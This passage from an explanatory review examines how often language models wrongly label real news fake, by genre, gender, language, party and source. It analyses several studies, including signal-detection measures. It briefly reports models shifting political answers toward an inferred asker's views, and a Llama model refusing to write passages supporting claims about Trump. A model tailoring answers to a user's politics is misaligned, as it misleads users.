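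The same instability complicates the original figure of 17.5%. DeepSeek called 155 of the 1,421 entertainment articles (10.9%) fake on both runs. The overall rate on a second run might be higher, because some articles that it first accepted could have been called fake the second time. Lai did not re-run the 28 hard-news errors either, so the gap between the genres can't be calculated from repeated verdicts.

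Lai's trial of GPT-5.2 covered only 44 articles. With the neutral prompt, the model called 33 of them fake. The expert prompt corrected just three of those errors and added seven new ones among the 11 articles that GPT-5.2 had accepted. Those seven may exaggerate the prompt's harm. DeepSeek's trial articles all came from its earlier false positives, and if GPT-5.2's did too, the 11 were borderline stories that it had already rejected once. None of the four prompts gave a net improvement.

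### The reasons the models gave

Lai read the one-sentence reasons for 85 of the wrong flags on entertainment stories (60 from DeepSeek-V3.2 and 25 from GPT-5.2) and sorted them by type of doubt.

| Reason for calling the story fake | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Private life cannot be verified | 29 | 34% |
| Distrust of entertainment journalism as a genre | 21 | 25% |
| Both | 6 | 7% |
| Other or unclear | 29 | 34% |

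The models gave the first kind of reason for stories about romances, family tensions, injuries and health. They treated such claims as doubtful because no public institution had confirmed them, but entertainment reporters routinely confirm private matters through interviews, representatives and court filings. In the second group, the models seemed to treat the type of journalism as a reason to doubt the story.

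These shares can't be generalized to all the false positives. One person coded a convenience sample, and half of the DeepSeek cases were included because the expert prompt had corrected them. The models' stated reasons may not explain their verdicts either, because the answer format had each model output the label "fake" first and its reason last.

### Real news that a chatbot has reworded

Lai's hard-news rewrites were also machine-written, and some detectors can label a real story fake for that reason alone. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, found this problem in an older type of system. They used labelled examples to train small language models such as BERT and RoBERTa to sort articles into real and fake, whereas a chatbot may be given only instructions.

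The examples here included real articles by people, fake articles by people and fake articles by ChatGPT. They included no real articles in ChatGPT's wording. The researchers then had ChatGPT paraphrase real news and gave the results to the detectors. These are the false-positive rates for the larger version of each detector on celebrity news:

| Detector | Real news as people wrote it | Real news reworded by ChatGPT | Reworded real news, after retraining |
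|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 19% | 76% | 9% |
| BERT | 13% | 47% | 11% |
| ELECTRA | 20% | 68% | 9% |
| ALBERT | 7% | 42% | 6% |
| DeBERTa | 7% | 62% | 6% |

Two of the researchers gave samples of the originals and paraphrases nearly equal marks for readability, authenticity and style, although they were rating their own material.

Every machine-written article in the training data was fake, so the detectors could have learned to label all machine-written articles as fake. They did not rely completely on authorship, however. Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023) point out in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* that a detector that did would accept reworded real news about as often as it missed machine-written fakes. In the earlier experiment, RoBERTa accepted 24% of the reworded real articles but missed only 0.1% of the machine-written fakes.

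In this follow-up, Su and colleagues varied the mix of training examples. A detector trained only on human-written news, both real and fake, did almost as well on machine-written news as on human-written news. When a third of the fake examples were machine-written and all the real examples were human-written, accuracy on reworded real news dropped abruptly. When all the real examples were machine-written and all the fakes were human-written, the detector did poorly on real news written by people and caught only 4.4% of machine-written fakes. The kind of real news it wrongly flagged depended on which kind was missing from its training.

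The last column of the table comes from the 2023 experiment, in which Su and colleagues added reworded real news to the training examples. The false-positive rate on such articles fell steeply, and the detectors also caught more human-written fakes. But the before-and-after comparison leaves out human-written real news. In the follow-up, detectors trained on real and fake news from both people and machines tended to do worst on that category.

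An unfamiliar subject can have an even larger effect than unfamiliar wording. Su and colleagues trained detectors on human-written celebrity news and tested them on political news. Accuracy on real human-written articles fell by 52 percentage points for RoBERTa, 40 for BERT and 30 for DeBERTa, but by only 7 for ELECTRA and 5 for ALBERT. The test included only 97 real political articles, but the largest drops are far too big to be sampling error. These detectors did worse on political news than on celebrity news, the reverse of what Lai's results might suggest, so detectors do not inherently flag entertainment stories more often.

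A later, broader test doesn't show whether the problem with rewording persists. In *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, Das and Dodge (2025) ran 17 detectors on original and paraphrased text. Every detector was less accurate on paraphrased news about COVID-19. BERT's accuracy, for instance, fell from 93.0% to 87.7% with the most damaging of three paraphrasing tools. On short political statements, paraphrasing sometimes lowered accuracy and sometimes raised it. Das and Dodge paraphrased both real and fake items and reported combined scores, so the lost accuracy could come from rejected real news, missed fakes or both.

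These findings matter for newsrooms whose real articles pass through a trained detector, because reporters now use AI to draft or polish their copy. They don't show that a current chatbot given only instructions penalises machine-written news.

### Statements by men and women

Chatbots' verdicts on short claims can also depend on how the speaker is described. In *Unequal Verdicts*, Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026) tested the effect of the speaker's gender. They used 8,243 statements from PolitiFact, counting 4,805 as true and 3,438 as false. Each statement came with three versions of the speaker's job title, such as "Assembly Member", "Assemblyman" and "Assemblywoman". Six models had to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE".

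One false claim was that illegal immigration cost a state's taxpayers over $3 billion a year. GPT-4.1 Mini rejected it when the speaker was called an "assembly member" or "assemblywoman" but accepted it when the speaker was called an "assemblyman".

Depending on the model, 9.8% to 35.1% of statements got a different verdict for at least one of the three titles. Switching only between the male and female versions changed 6.5% to 23.6% of verdicts. Five of the six models gave inconsistent verdicts more often on true statements than on false ones, by 1.6 to 8.0 percentage points.

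Chalehchaleh and colleagues attribute these changes to the gender cues, but their figures don't establish that. They ran the models at default settings, which normally include some randomness, and don't report how often a verdict changed when the job title stayed the same. Without that baseline, nobody can tell how many of the changes were related to gender. The least stable model, Llama-3.2 3B, changed about 23% of its verdicts between any two of the three titles, as one would expect if most of the changes were random.

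Random changes should cancel out, however, so a consistent lean in one direction is better evidence of bias. Gemma-3 12B and Llama-3.1 8B both called statements false more often when the speaker was a man, by 2.3 percentage points. Phi-4 and Qwen-3 leaned against women by less than one point, and GPT-4.1 Mini showed no significant lean. For each model, the study also reported the larger of two gaps between men and women, one in false-positive rates and the other in recall on false statements. That figure was never more than about 2.8 points, so the gap in false-positive rates can't have been larger than that. DeepSeek's gap between entertainment and hard news was more than three times as wide.

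Some of the invented titles are also odd, such as "Male Judge", which few people would write, and "Former Female President", since the United States has never had a female president. If a model recognised a well-known quotation, the mismatch with its real speaker might affect the label. All six models are small or fairly old, and they were tested on politicians' statements, so the results may not carry over to the leading chatbots or to news reports.

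### Languages, topics and opinions

The largest comparison, *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025), covers 61,514 fact-checked claims in 30 languages. Five models labelled each claim true or false, or answered "no verdict". GPT-4o, the most accurate, correctly labelled 73% of the claims on which it gave a verdict, but it gave no verdict on 43% of all claims.

The researchers broke down the errors in most detail for GPT-3.5:

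| Comparison | Higher error rate | Lower error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Serbian 49.9%, Arabic 46.0% | Dutch 12.5%, German 17.1% |
| Topic | Economy and environment 37.1% | Health and pandemics 21.9% |
| Form of the claim | Stated as fact 41.2% | Expressed as opinion 21.3% |

All five models did worse on claims stated as fact. GPT-4o, for example, was 64.8% accurate on those and 78.8% accurate on opinions.

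Saju and colleagues don't report how many true claims were called false, how many false claims were called true, or what share of the claims in each group were true. A Serbian error rate of 49.9% could therefore mean that GPT-3.5 rejected many true claims, accepted many false ones, or did both. In one of their published examples, GPT-3.5 rejected a true Serbian claim about a 40% rise in agricultural exports, but one example doesn't show how common such errors are.

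Without those shares, it isn't even certain that the models treated the groups differently. If *t* is the share of claims in a group that are true, then

error rate = *t* × false-positive rate + (1 − *t*) × false-negative rate.

A model that rejects 50% of true claims and accepts 15% of false ones, whatever the language or topic, would have an error rate of 18.5% in a group where 10% of the claims are true, and 36% in a group where 60% are true. The second group would look much harder, even though the model treats true and false claims the same way in both. The effect reverses for a model that accepts false claims more often than it rejects true ones.

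The mix of true and false claims may well vary between groups, because fact-checkers in different countries choose different things to check. A difference in the mix could also help explain why GPT-3.5 correctly judged 66% of claims from before its training cutoff but about 80% of later ones, which it should have known less about. If more of the later claims were false, a model that tends to answer "false" would score better on them without knowing anything about the events.

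Another problem with the comparison between facts and opinions is that it relies on GPT-3.5 to decide which claims are opinions. The researchers agreed with it on 48 of the 50 claims they checked, but their published sample labels as an opinion the German claim that the coronavirus contains parts of HIV and therefore came from a laboratory. This is a false factual claim, and all five models correctly rejected it. If the opinion group contains many conspiracy theories that are this easy to reject, the models' better scores there may have little to do with how people phrase their claims.

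The researchers counted claims as false if fact-checkers had rated them partly true or misleading, so a model that misjudged one had always accepted it. GPT-3.5 made more errors on these claims than on plainly false ones, but none of those errors was a false positive. The data set is public, so anyone who re-ran the models could count false positives and accepted false claims separately for each language and topic.

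## Does the political leaning of a story or its source change the verdict?

Compared with expert ratings, several language models favour left-leaning news outlets over right-leaning ones. It is much less clear whether models also call true stories false more often when the stories favour one party, because hardly any published studies report false-positive rates by the party a story favours.

People often confuse these two claims with each other and with a third, that a model judges the same text differently when the prompt names a different source. A model could do any of these things without doing the others. For example, a model that rates Fox News as unreliable might still label every accurate headline that helps the Republicans as real when given only the headline.

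### True stories that favour one party

A direct test would sort stories known to be true by the party they help and compare how often a model calls each group false. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent…* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) describes a suitable set of headlines. The researchers collected 200 recent political headlines, half of them false, and had 356 Americans rate how good each would be for Democrats or Republicans if it were true. They dropped 43 that favoured neither side, sorted the rest by whether they were true and which party they favoured, and drew 33 at random from each of the four groups.

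Their two experiments were mainly about readers, though. They gave GPT-5.1 a web search limited to either left-leaning or right-leaning outlets, and told it to reflect that side's principles. It could answer "True", "False" or "Unverifiable". Across the experiments, the left version labelled 88% to 91% of true headlines correctly, and the right version 80% to 86%. Some of the remaining answers were "Unverifiable", so the false-positive rate was at most 12% for the left version and 20% for the right.

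Those figures combine headlines that help Democrats with headlines that help Republicans, so they don't show whether either version rejected one party's good news more often. Splitting the figures by party would reveal only a very large gap. If a chatbot mislabelled 3 of the 33 true headlines on one side, it would have to mislabel about 11 on the other for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

The 40 headlines that DeVerna and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 are even less useful for this purpose. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), half of the true headlines favoured each party, so there were only ten per side. Even if all four of GPT-3.5's false positives in the 2023 run had favoured the same party, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

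*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) found a difference between German parties, but in how a model responded to false claims rather than real news. The researchers asked several models questions about German politics, some of which contained misinformation. When OpenAI's GPT model had shown knowledge of the facts, it challenged the misinformation most often in questions about the far-right AfD (56.94%) and the left-wing Die Linke (51.58%). It also tended to reject claims about the AfD when its knowledge was weak. The researchers call this excessive but are cautious about attributing it to political bias.

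Rejecting a false claim is the right answer, so this result shows higher recall on false claims about the AfD. But a model whose rejections don't depend on knowledge might also reject true claims about the party. Testing that would require a matching set of true claims.

Researchers could run a larger test by grouping true claims by the speaker's party and counting how many each model called false. The PolitiFact data that DeVerna and colleagues used in 2025 are public and list the person or account behind each claim. However, a speaker's party is only a rough guide to whom a claim helps, since politicians sometimes say things that are awkward for their own side.

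### The same words from a different source

Researchers test whether the source matters by keeping the text the same and changing only its attribution. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, including pandemic lockdowns, healthcare systems and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, giving 192,000 ratings in total. One condition named no source. The others attributed the statement to "a person", to a person from France, China or the United States, to an unnamed language model, or to one of the four models.

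Without a named source, the models mostly agreed with one another's statements, with average scores above 90%. Attributing a statement to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. The largest overall drop, 6.18%, came from DeepSeek Reasoner, which is itself Chinese. The effect was generally stronger on international politics, a group of topics that covered Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza:

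| Model | Drop in agreement when "a person from China" was the source |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24.43% |
| Grok 2 | 14.22% |
| Mistral | 4.51% (not statistically significant) |
| o3-mini | 2.64% |

These drops are measured against prompts that named no source. On various topics, DeepSeek, Grok 2 and Mistral agreed more with a statement when the prompt named no author, so part of each drop may come from naming any source. But Germani and Spitale also report a marked drop when they compare "a person from China" with "a person", so nationality does seem to matter.

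One example suggests that the models marked statements down when the opinion did not fit the speaker's nationality, and not simply because the speaker was Chinese. DeepSeek gave a statement in favour of Taiwanese independence a score of 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". The reason it gave was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements from a Chinese person (1.17%) and slightly less with those from an American (1.47%).

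These results apply only indirectly to news verdicts, because the models were scoring agreement with opinions, many of which can't be true or false in the way a news report can. A lower score also changes a verdict only if it crosses the cut-off. With a cut-off of 50%, the fall from 85% to 0% would reverse the verdict, but a fall from 95% to 89% would not.

Party names can have a similar effect. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), models labelled political statements about immigration that were attributed to different Austrian parties. Naming the Greens and naming the far-right FPÖ shifted the labels in opposite directions. In an earlier experiment with human coders, only those two parties had made a difference, but naming the centre-left SPÖ or the centre-right ÖVP also shifted the models' labels. Here too, the models were judging a statement's position on immigration, not whether it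 was true.

*Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) comes closer to fact-checking. Models judged statements from a fake-news benchmark, with each statement shown alone, with the speaker's name, with the speaker's party, or with both. GPT-4 and Gemini became marginally more accurate when given the speaker's name, but adding the party did not clearly help. The speakers and parties were real, however, and a speaker's record can be legitimate evidence about a claim. Isolating bias would require swapping the party on the same true statement and counting the changed verdicts, much as Chalehchaleh and colleagues did with men's and women's job titles.

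The apparent politics of the person asking can also affect a model's answers. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) measured how often models' answers to survey questions were closer to Democrats' views than to Republicans'. That share was lower when the prompt described the asker as a Republican than as a Democrat. Answers differed greatly from the default when the asker was introduced as a researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation. A researcher at the liberal Center for American Progress got much the same answers as an academic with no stated politics. The questions were about opinions, so it is unclear whether true-or-false verdicts shift as much, but an audit of political bias should at least keep the description of the asker constant.

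### Ratings of left-leaning and right-leaning outlets

Studies of outlets are larger, and most have similar results. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, gave models only the web address of a news site and asked for a credibility score from 0 to 1. The current version of their study covers 7,523 sites and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The models' ratings correlated strongly with one another (an average rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 means an identical order) but only moderately with those of human experts (0.50).

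For 2,683 of the sites, Yang and Menczer also had a score for political leaning, based on whether Democrats or Republicans shared the site more on Twitter. Experts rated left-leaning sites higher on average, so comparing the models' ratings directly would have been misleading. Yang and Menczer instead subtracted the expert rating from the model's rating for each site and compared the differences. Relative to the experts, seven of the nine models rated left-leaning sites significantly higher than right-leaning ones, all but GPT-4 and o1-mini.

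Poor knowledge of the sites is unlikely to explain this. A rater who knows little about individual sites tends to score them all near the average, which overrates bad sites and underrates good ones. The left-leaning sites had better expert ratings, so this kind of error would have made the models look too harsh on them.

The size of the bias is harder to determine because Yang and Menczer report it as t-statistics, which grow with the number of sites as well as with the size of the gap. If a model rated all 2,683 sites, half of them on each side, and the differences had a standard deviation of 0.2, a gap of 0.015 on the 0-to-1 scale would be statistically significant. The result is good evidence that a lean exists, but not that it is big enough to change many verdicts.

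The left-leaning bias was also easy to reverse. When Yang and Menczer told the models to identify as a Republican, all nine favoured right-leaning sites. When they were told to identify as an Independent, five models showed no significant bias and four still leaned left.

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, used a yes-or-no label, so their results are closer to a false-positive rate. They gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 news sites, asked whether each site was reliable, and compared the answers with those of NewsGuard, whose journalists rate news sites. The models correctly identified 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites, but GPT-4o mini also called 32% of the reliable sites unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%.

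Loru and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 40 sites for each combination of reliability and political leaning. Among sites that NewsGuard considered reliable, the models called right-leaning ones unreliable more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. This comparison is the best evidence of a political gap in false positives, because it includes only sites with the same reference label. The researchers show the rates in a chart but don't state them in the text.

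Even so, "reliable" covers a wide range of quality. If the reliable right-leaning sites were closer to the borderline than the left-leaning ones, a model with no political lean would still reject more of the right-leaning sites. The models did often reject borderline sites. On a second expert scale, from Media Bias/Fact Check, GPT-4o mini called 75% of medium-credibility sites unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 77%. Comparing left- and right-leaning sites with the same expert scores would show how much of the gap remains.

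Loru and colleagues suggest that extremist language and misinformation often occur together in training data, so the models may classify legitimate right-leaning journalism as unreliable when its wording is similar to that of unreliable right-leaning journalism. They don't think their result shows that the models are biased toward a party.

The models in both studies are now fairly old. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) is a newer study of how Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-OSS 120B rate 27 American and 20 German outlets. It compares the models' ratings with those of experts and with surveys of how each political camp rates the outlets. All three models agreed strongly with the experts. For American outlets, their ratings were closest to those of the centre-left, while the German results were mixed.

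Similarity to one camp's opinions doesn't prove bias, though. If the centre-left's ratings of American outlets are closer to the experts', a model that matched the experts would look centre-left too. The models may have seen the expert ratings in training. GPT-OSS named one of the rating sources in 1.8% of its explanations.

None of these studies tested individual stories. How a model rates an outlet could affect its verdict on a story if the prompt names the publisher, or if the model searches the web and selects which results to rely on. The rating is much less likely to affect the verdict when someone pastes in an unattributed claim and the model answers without searching.

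### The sources that chatbots cite

DeVerna and colleagues looked at which websites search-enabled models cited when they checked PolitiFact claims. Gemini rarely gave links, so the analysis covers GPT-4o Search and its smaller version, which included a link in 59% to 72% of their answers. The links tended to go to highly reliable sites with left-leaning audiences. The most common combination was a perfect NewsGuard score and a leaning of −0.3, on a scale from −1 (shared only by Democrats) to +1 (shared only by Republicans). Those are PolitiFact's own ratings, but the pattern remained when the researchers excluded PolitiFact.

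DeVerna and colleagues don't settle why the citations lean left. The models or their search tools may favour left-leaning sites, or the most accurate sites on these topics may have more Democratic readers. Whatever the cause, left-leaning citations don't establish that the verdicts lean left. The score describes who shares a website, not what its articles say, and a site with mostly Democratic readers can correctly report that a Republican's claim is true. The GPT models also linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 44% to 59% of their answers, which was a sensible way to do the task because the test used PolitiFact's ratings as the correct answers.

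To show that sources bias the verdicts, researchers would have to change the sources and see which verdicts change. He and colleagues did something similar with their left and right chatbots. The right version did somewhat worse than the left one, but still labelled at least 80% of true headlines correctly. They can't attribute that difference to the sources alone, because the two versions also had different political instructions. Both were also supposed to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible, which probably made their answers more alike.

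*(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) steered a fact-checking system built on Llama 3.1 towards different sides of a claim. About half of the documents each version retrieved were unique to it, but the overall mix of verdicts shifted by only 4% in the version biased towards supporting claims and by less than 0.8% in the others. This suggests that very different documents can lead to a similar mix of verdicts, although individual verdicts may have changed in ways that cancel out, such as one claim going from true to false while another goes from false to true. The study also found a possible source of unfairness at an earlier stage, when the smallest Llama 3.1 model replied that it could not write a passage supporting claims about Trump.

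### When one side's posts get more flags

*@Grok Is This True?* analyses the English-language fact-checks that Grok and Perplexity gave users of X in 2025. Both chatbots rated a higher share of posts inaccurate for Republican-leaning accounts than for Democratic-leaning ones. This difference could arise because the models make more mistakes about Republicans' posts or because more of those posts are inaccurate.

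If *b* is the base rate among one side's posts, then

flag rate = *b* × recall on false posts + (1 − *b*) × false-positive rate.

Suppose a model catches 80% of false posts and wrongly flags 10% of true ones, whoever wrote them. Party A and Party B each publish 1,000 posts, but 10% of Party A's are false, compared with 30% of Party B's.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| False posts | 100 | 300 |
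| True posts | 900 | 700 |
| False posts flagged | 80 | 240 |
| True posts flagged | 90 | 70 |
| All posts flagged | 170 (17%) | 310 (31%) |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 53% | 23% |

The model flags nearly twice as many posts from Party B as from Party A, even though its error rates are the same for both parties. Party A has more true posts wrongly flagged. To bring Party B's total down to Party A's 170, the model would have to miss many more of Party B's false posts, so equal flag rates would not be a sign of fairness here.

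Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) make this argument about account suspensions in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, a study of 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US election. According to Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing* (2024), Trump supporters were 4.4 times as likely as Biden supporters to be suspended, but they also shared many more links to untrustworthy sites. Mosleh and colleagues conclude that even a neutral policy could have produced unequal suspensions, though they don't claim to have shown that Twitter's policy was neutral.

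Critics reply that the argument depends on who decides what is false. Reason magazine raised this issue in its report on the study, which it contrasted with JD Vance's view that such disparities come from political bias. If fact-checkers are harsher on one party, the base rates in the table are wrong, and so are the error rates calculated from them.

Suppose that, in the same example, only 100 of Party B's posts are really false, as with Party A, but fact-checkers have also wrongly labelled 200 of its true posts false. A model that has learned the fact-checkers' standards flags 80% of the posts they call false and 10% of the rest, again 310 in total. Measured against the fact-checkers' labels, its false-positive rate is still 10% for both parties. But it actually flags 230 of Party B's 900 true posts, or 26%. Nobody could tell this situation from the one in the table using the fact-checkers'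 labels alone.

Researchers have looked for labels that don't come from fact-checkers. In the study by Mosleh and colleagues, politically balanced groups and all-Republican panels each rated news sites. Slashdot reports that Trump supporters shared more links to untrustworthy sites under both sets of ratings.

In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) used X's Community Notes, which counts a post as misleading only when users with different viewpoints agree. By that standard, 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats were misleading, and the researchers found no meaningful surplus of Republicans on X that could explain the difference. Some of the difference could reflect which posts users choose to write notes on, but biased fact-checkers alone can't explain these results.

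This evidence makes it likely that Republicans' posts on X had a higher base rate of false content in the periods studied, which weakens any case for model bias that rests only on flag rates. It doesn't show that the models' errors are equal, because a model could respond to a real difference in base rates and still be too harsh on one side's true posts. That possibility hasn't been ruled out for Grok or Perplexity. In a sample of 100 posts, *@Grok Is This True?* found that their ratings matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% and 57.7% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Those figures combine both parties' posts and both kinds of error.

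A fair comparison would take true items from each side, with labels that raters from both parties accept, and compare the false-positive rates. It would also compare error rates on false items, since a model might label one side's claims as true whether or not they are. The two sides' items would need to match in subject, age and plausibility, because celebrity stories and recent events can cause false positives unrelated to party. The prompt, search tools and threshold would also have to stay the same.

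Researchers would need about 680 true items for each party to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a false-positive rate of 10% for one party and 15% for the other.

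## Is the model too suspicious, or unable to tell true from false?

A model may call many real stories fake because it leans towards "fake" whatever it reads, or because it is poor at telling real stories from fake ones. The false-positive rate alone doesn't show which is the cause. In recent tests, a classifier built on GPT-5.4 mini separated true political claims from false ones fairly well but leaned heavily towards "false". DeepSeek-V3.2 was worse at separating real entertainment stories from fake ones, and it leaned towards "real".

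The difference matters because moving the threshold for calling a story fake can correct a model's bias toward one label, but it can't make the model better at telling real news from fake.

### Separating ability from leaning

Signal detection theory began as a way to study how well people pick out a faint signal from background noise. *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News* (Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, 2022) applied it to misinformation.

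The theory assumes that a judge places each item on a scale according to how fake it seems. Fake items tend to land higher than real ones, but the two groups overlap, so some strange real stories land above some ordinary-looking fakes. The judge then labels everything above a cut-off "fake". The errors depend on how far apart the two groups are and where the cut-off lies.

In the standard version, each group forms a bell curve, and the two curves are equally wide. If *H* is recall on fake items and *F* is the false-positive rate, then

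d-prime = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −(z(*H*) + z(*F*)) / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

D-prime is the distance between the centres of the two groups. At zero, the judge flags real and fake items equally often, so its verdicts don't help to tell them apart. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the groups. It is zero when the judge makes both errors at the same rate, negative when the judge leans towards "fake" and positive when it leans towards "real".

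Suppose one judge flags 90% of fakes and 50% of real items, while another flags 50% of both. They have the same false-positive rate, but the first judge has a d-prime of 1.28 and a *c* of −0.64, which indicates some ability to tell real from fake and a lean towards "fake". The second scores zero on both measures, so it does no better than chance and leans neither way.

Batailler and colleagues treat "real" as the signal, which reverses the sign of *c* but leaves d-prime unchanged. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% makes d-prime infinite, so researchers adjust such rates before calculating it. One common method replaces 0% with 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of items, so 0 out of 20 becomes 2.5%.

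### When training makes people more suspicious

Studies of human readers show why it matters to distinguish suspicion from the ability to tell true from false. Bad News and Go Viral! are browser games that aim to help players recognise misinformation by teaching them the tricks behind it. Earlier evaluations found that players rated fake news as less reliable after a game. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five of those studies. Where the true and fake items were comparable, the games did not make players better at telling them apart, but made them more likely to call any item false, including true ones.

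Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves, which plot recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen fake item looks more fake to the judge than a randomly chosen real one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination, and it doesn't assume that scores for real and fake items follow bell curves of equal width. Subtracting people's average rating for false items from their average for true ones is simpler but less reliable because, as Higham and colleagues have argued, the difference also depends on how people use the rating scale.

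Other researchers disagree about the games. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos both improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. But *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) found no significant change in discrimination or leaning among 150 Indian participants who played Bad News. An earlier Indian study had found a clear improvement, but it gave everybody one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards. The later set may have been easier to judge, so Seabrooke and colleagues reversed the order for about half their participants.

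Seabrooke and colleagues also question the first evaluation of Bad News, in which discrimination did improve. That evaluation used true headlines that had received wide press coverage and false ones that the researchers had made up. The Penn State competition had the same flaw. A high d-prime in such a test may partly reflect familiarity with the real items.

People seem to lean towards "fake" even without training. Wack and Warren cite a meta-analysis of 67 experimental articles in which participants were worse at recognising true news than false news.

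### Two models with opposite leanings

GPT-5.4 mini's figures come from a study of X's Community Notes. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) compared how many misleading posts people wrote before and after a note corrected them. The study used GPT-5.4 mini, without web search, to score about 2.57 million posts from 0 (not misleading) to 1 (extremely misleading), with 0.86 as the threshold for calling a post misleading.

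To check the method, they ran it on 2,159 claims that PolitiFact had rated. It flagged 92.3% of the false or mostly false claims but passed only 52.2% of the true or mostly true ones, which makes its false-positive rate 47.8%. So

d-prime = z(0.923) − z(0.478) = 1.426 + 0.055 = 1.48

*c* = −(1.426 − 0.055) / 2 = −0.69

For DeepSeek-V3.2, the rates that Lai measured on entertainment news give

d-prime = z(0.513) − z(0.175) = 0.033 + 0.935 = 0.97

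*c* = −(0.033 − 0.935) / 2 = +0.45

The table adds GPT-3.5's results from the 2024 headline test, in which it could answer only "True" or "False".

| Model and material | Recall on fake items | False-positive rate | d-prime | *c* | Leans towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, PolitiFact claims | 92.3% | 47.8% | 1.48 | −0.69 | "Fake" |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, entertainment stories | 51.3% | 17.5% | 0.97 | +0.45 | "Real" |
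| GPT-3.5, political headlines | 90% | 65% | 0.90 | −0.83 | "Fake" |

DeepSeek and GPT-3.5 have almost the same d-prime, although their false-positive rates are 17.5% and 65% respectively. Nearly all of that difference comes from how biased each model is towards answering "fake". The formulas imply that if DeepSeek had been as biased as GPT-3.5, it would have caught about 91% of the fake entertainment stories but also labelled about 64% of the real ones fake.

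DeepSeek's two rates come from separate runs, and its verdicts were unstable, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain its bias. Even if we take the values within the two rates' 95% ranges that bring *c* closest to zero, *c* is still about +0.35.

For GPT-3.5, 20 true and 20 false headlines are enough to show a lean toward answering "false", but too few to measure precisely how well the model tells true from false. A rough 95% range for *c*, which measures the lean, runs from −1.3 to −0.4. The range for d-prime, which measures the ability, runs from about 0 to 1.8, so the model may have had almost no ability to tell those headlines apart.

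The differences in d-prime between rows don't show which model is better, because the material differs too. For instance, Chuai and colleagues' PolitiFact set has no "Half True" claims, which probably made it easier.

The criterion also depends on the material. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham warn that measured response bias can change because the items differ, even if the judge's cut-off stays the same. If a test contained only bizarre stories, both real and fake, they would all be higher on the scale. A model with an unchanged cut-off would flag more of both kinds, and *c* would fall. So −0.69 describes how GPT-5.4 mini answered on those claims at that threshold, and the same model could show a different bias on other news.

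### Scores in the right order, but too many flags

GPT-5.4 mini's average scores followed the order of PolitiFact's ratings. So did those of the full-sized GPT-5.4, which Chuai and colleagues ran on the same claims for comparison.

| | Claims | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, "True" | 67 | 0.656 | 0.369 |
| Average score, "Mostly True" | 134 | 0.763 | 0.545 |
| Average score, "Mostly False" | 200 | 0.873 | 0.774 |
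| Average score, "False" | 1,758 | 0.918 | 0.895 |
| Threshold | | 0.86 | 0.742 |
| Recall on false claims | | 92.3% | 90.8% |
| False-positive rate | | 47.8% | 34.3% |
| d-prime | | 1.48 | 1.73 |
| *c* | | −0.69 | −0.46 |

GPT-5.4 mini gave even "True" claims an average score of 0.656, so the obvious threshold of 0.5 would have been far too low. The high scores may be partly due to the prompt's instructions to look for missing context, unverified claims presented as fact and jokes that readers might take seriously, all of which can occur in a literally true statement.

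Chuai and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.86 because it lay just below the likely range for the average "Mostly False" score. This rule doesn't depend on how many true claims score above the threshold, and a different threshold would have separated true and false claims better. In their study, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two distributions, was 0.625 for the scores of true and false claims. That is also the largest difference between recall and false-positive rate that any threshold can achieve. At 0.86 the difference is only 0.923 − 0.478, or 0.445.

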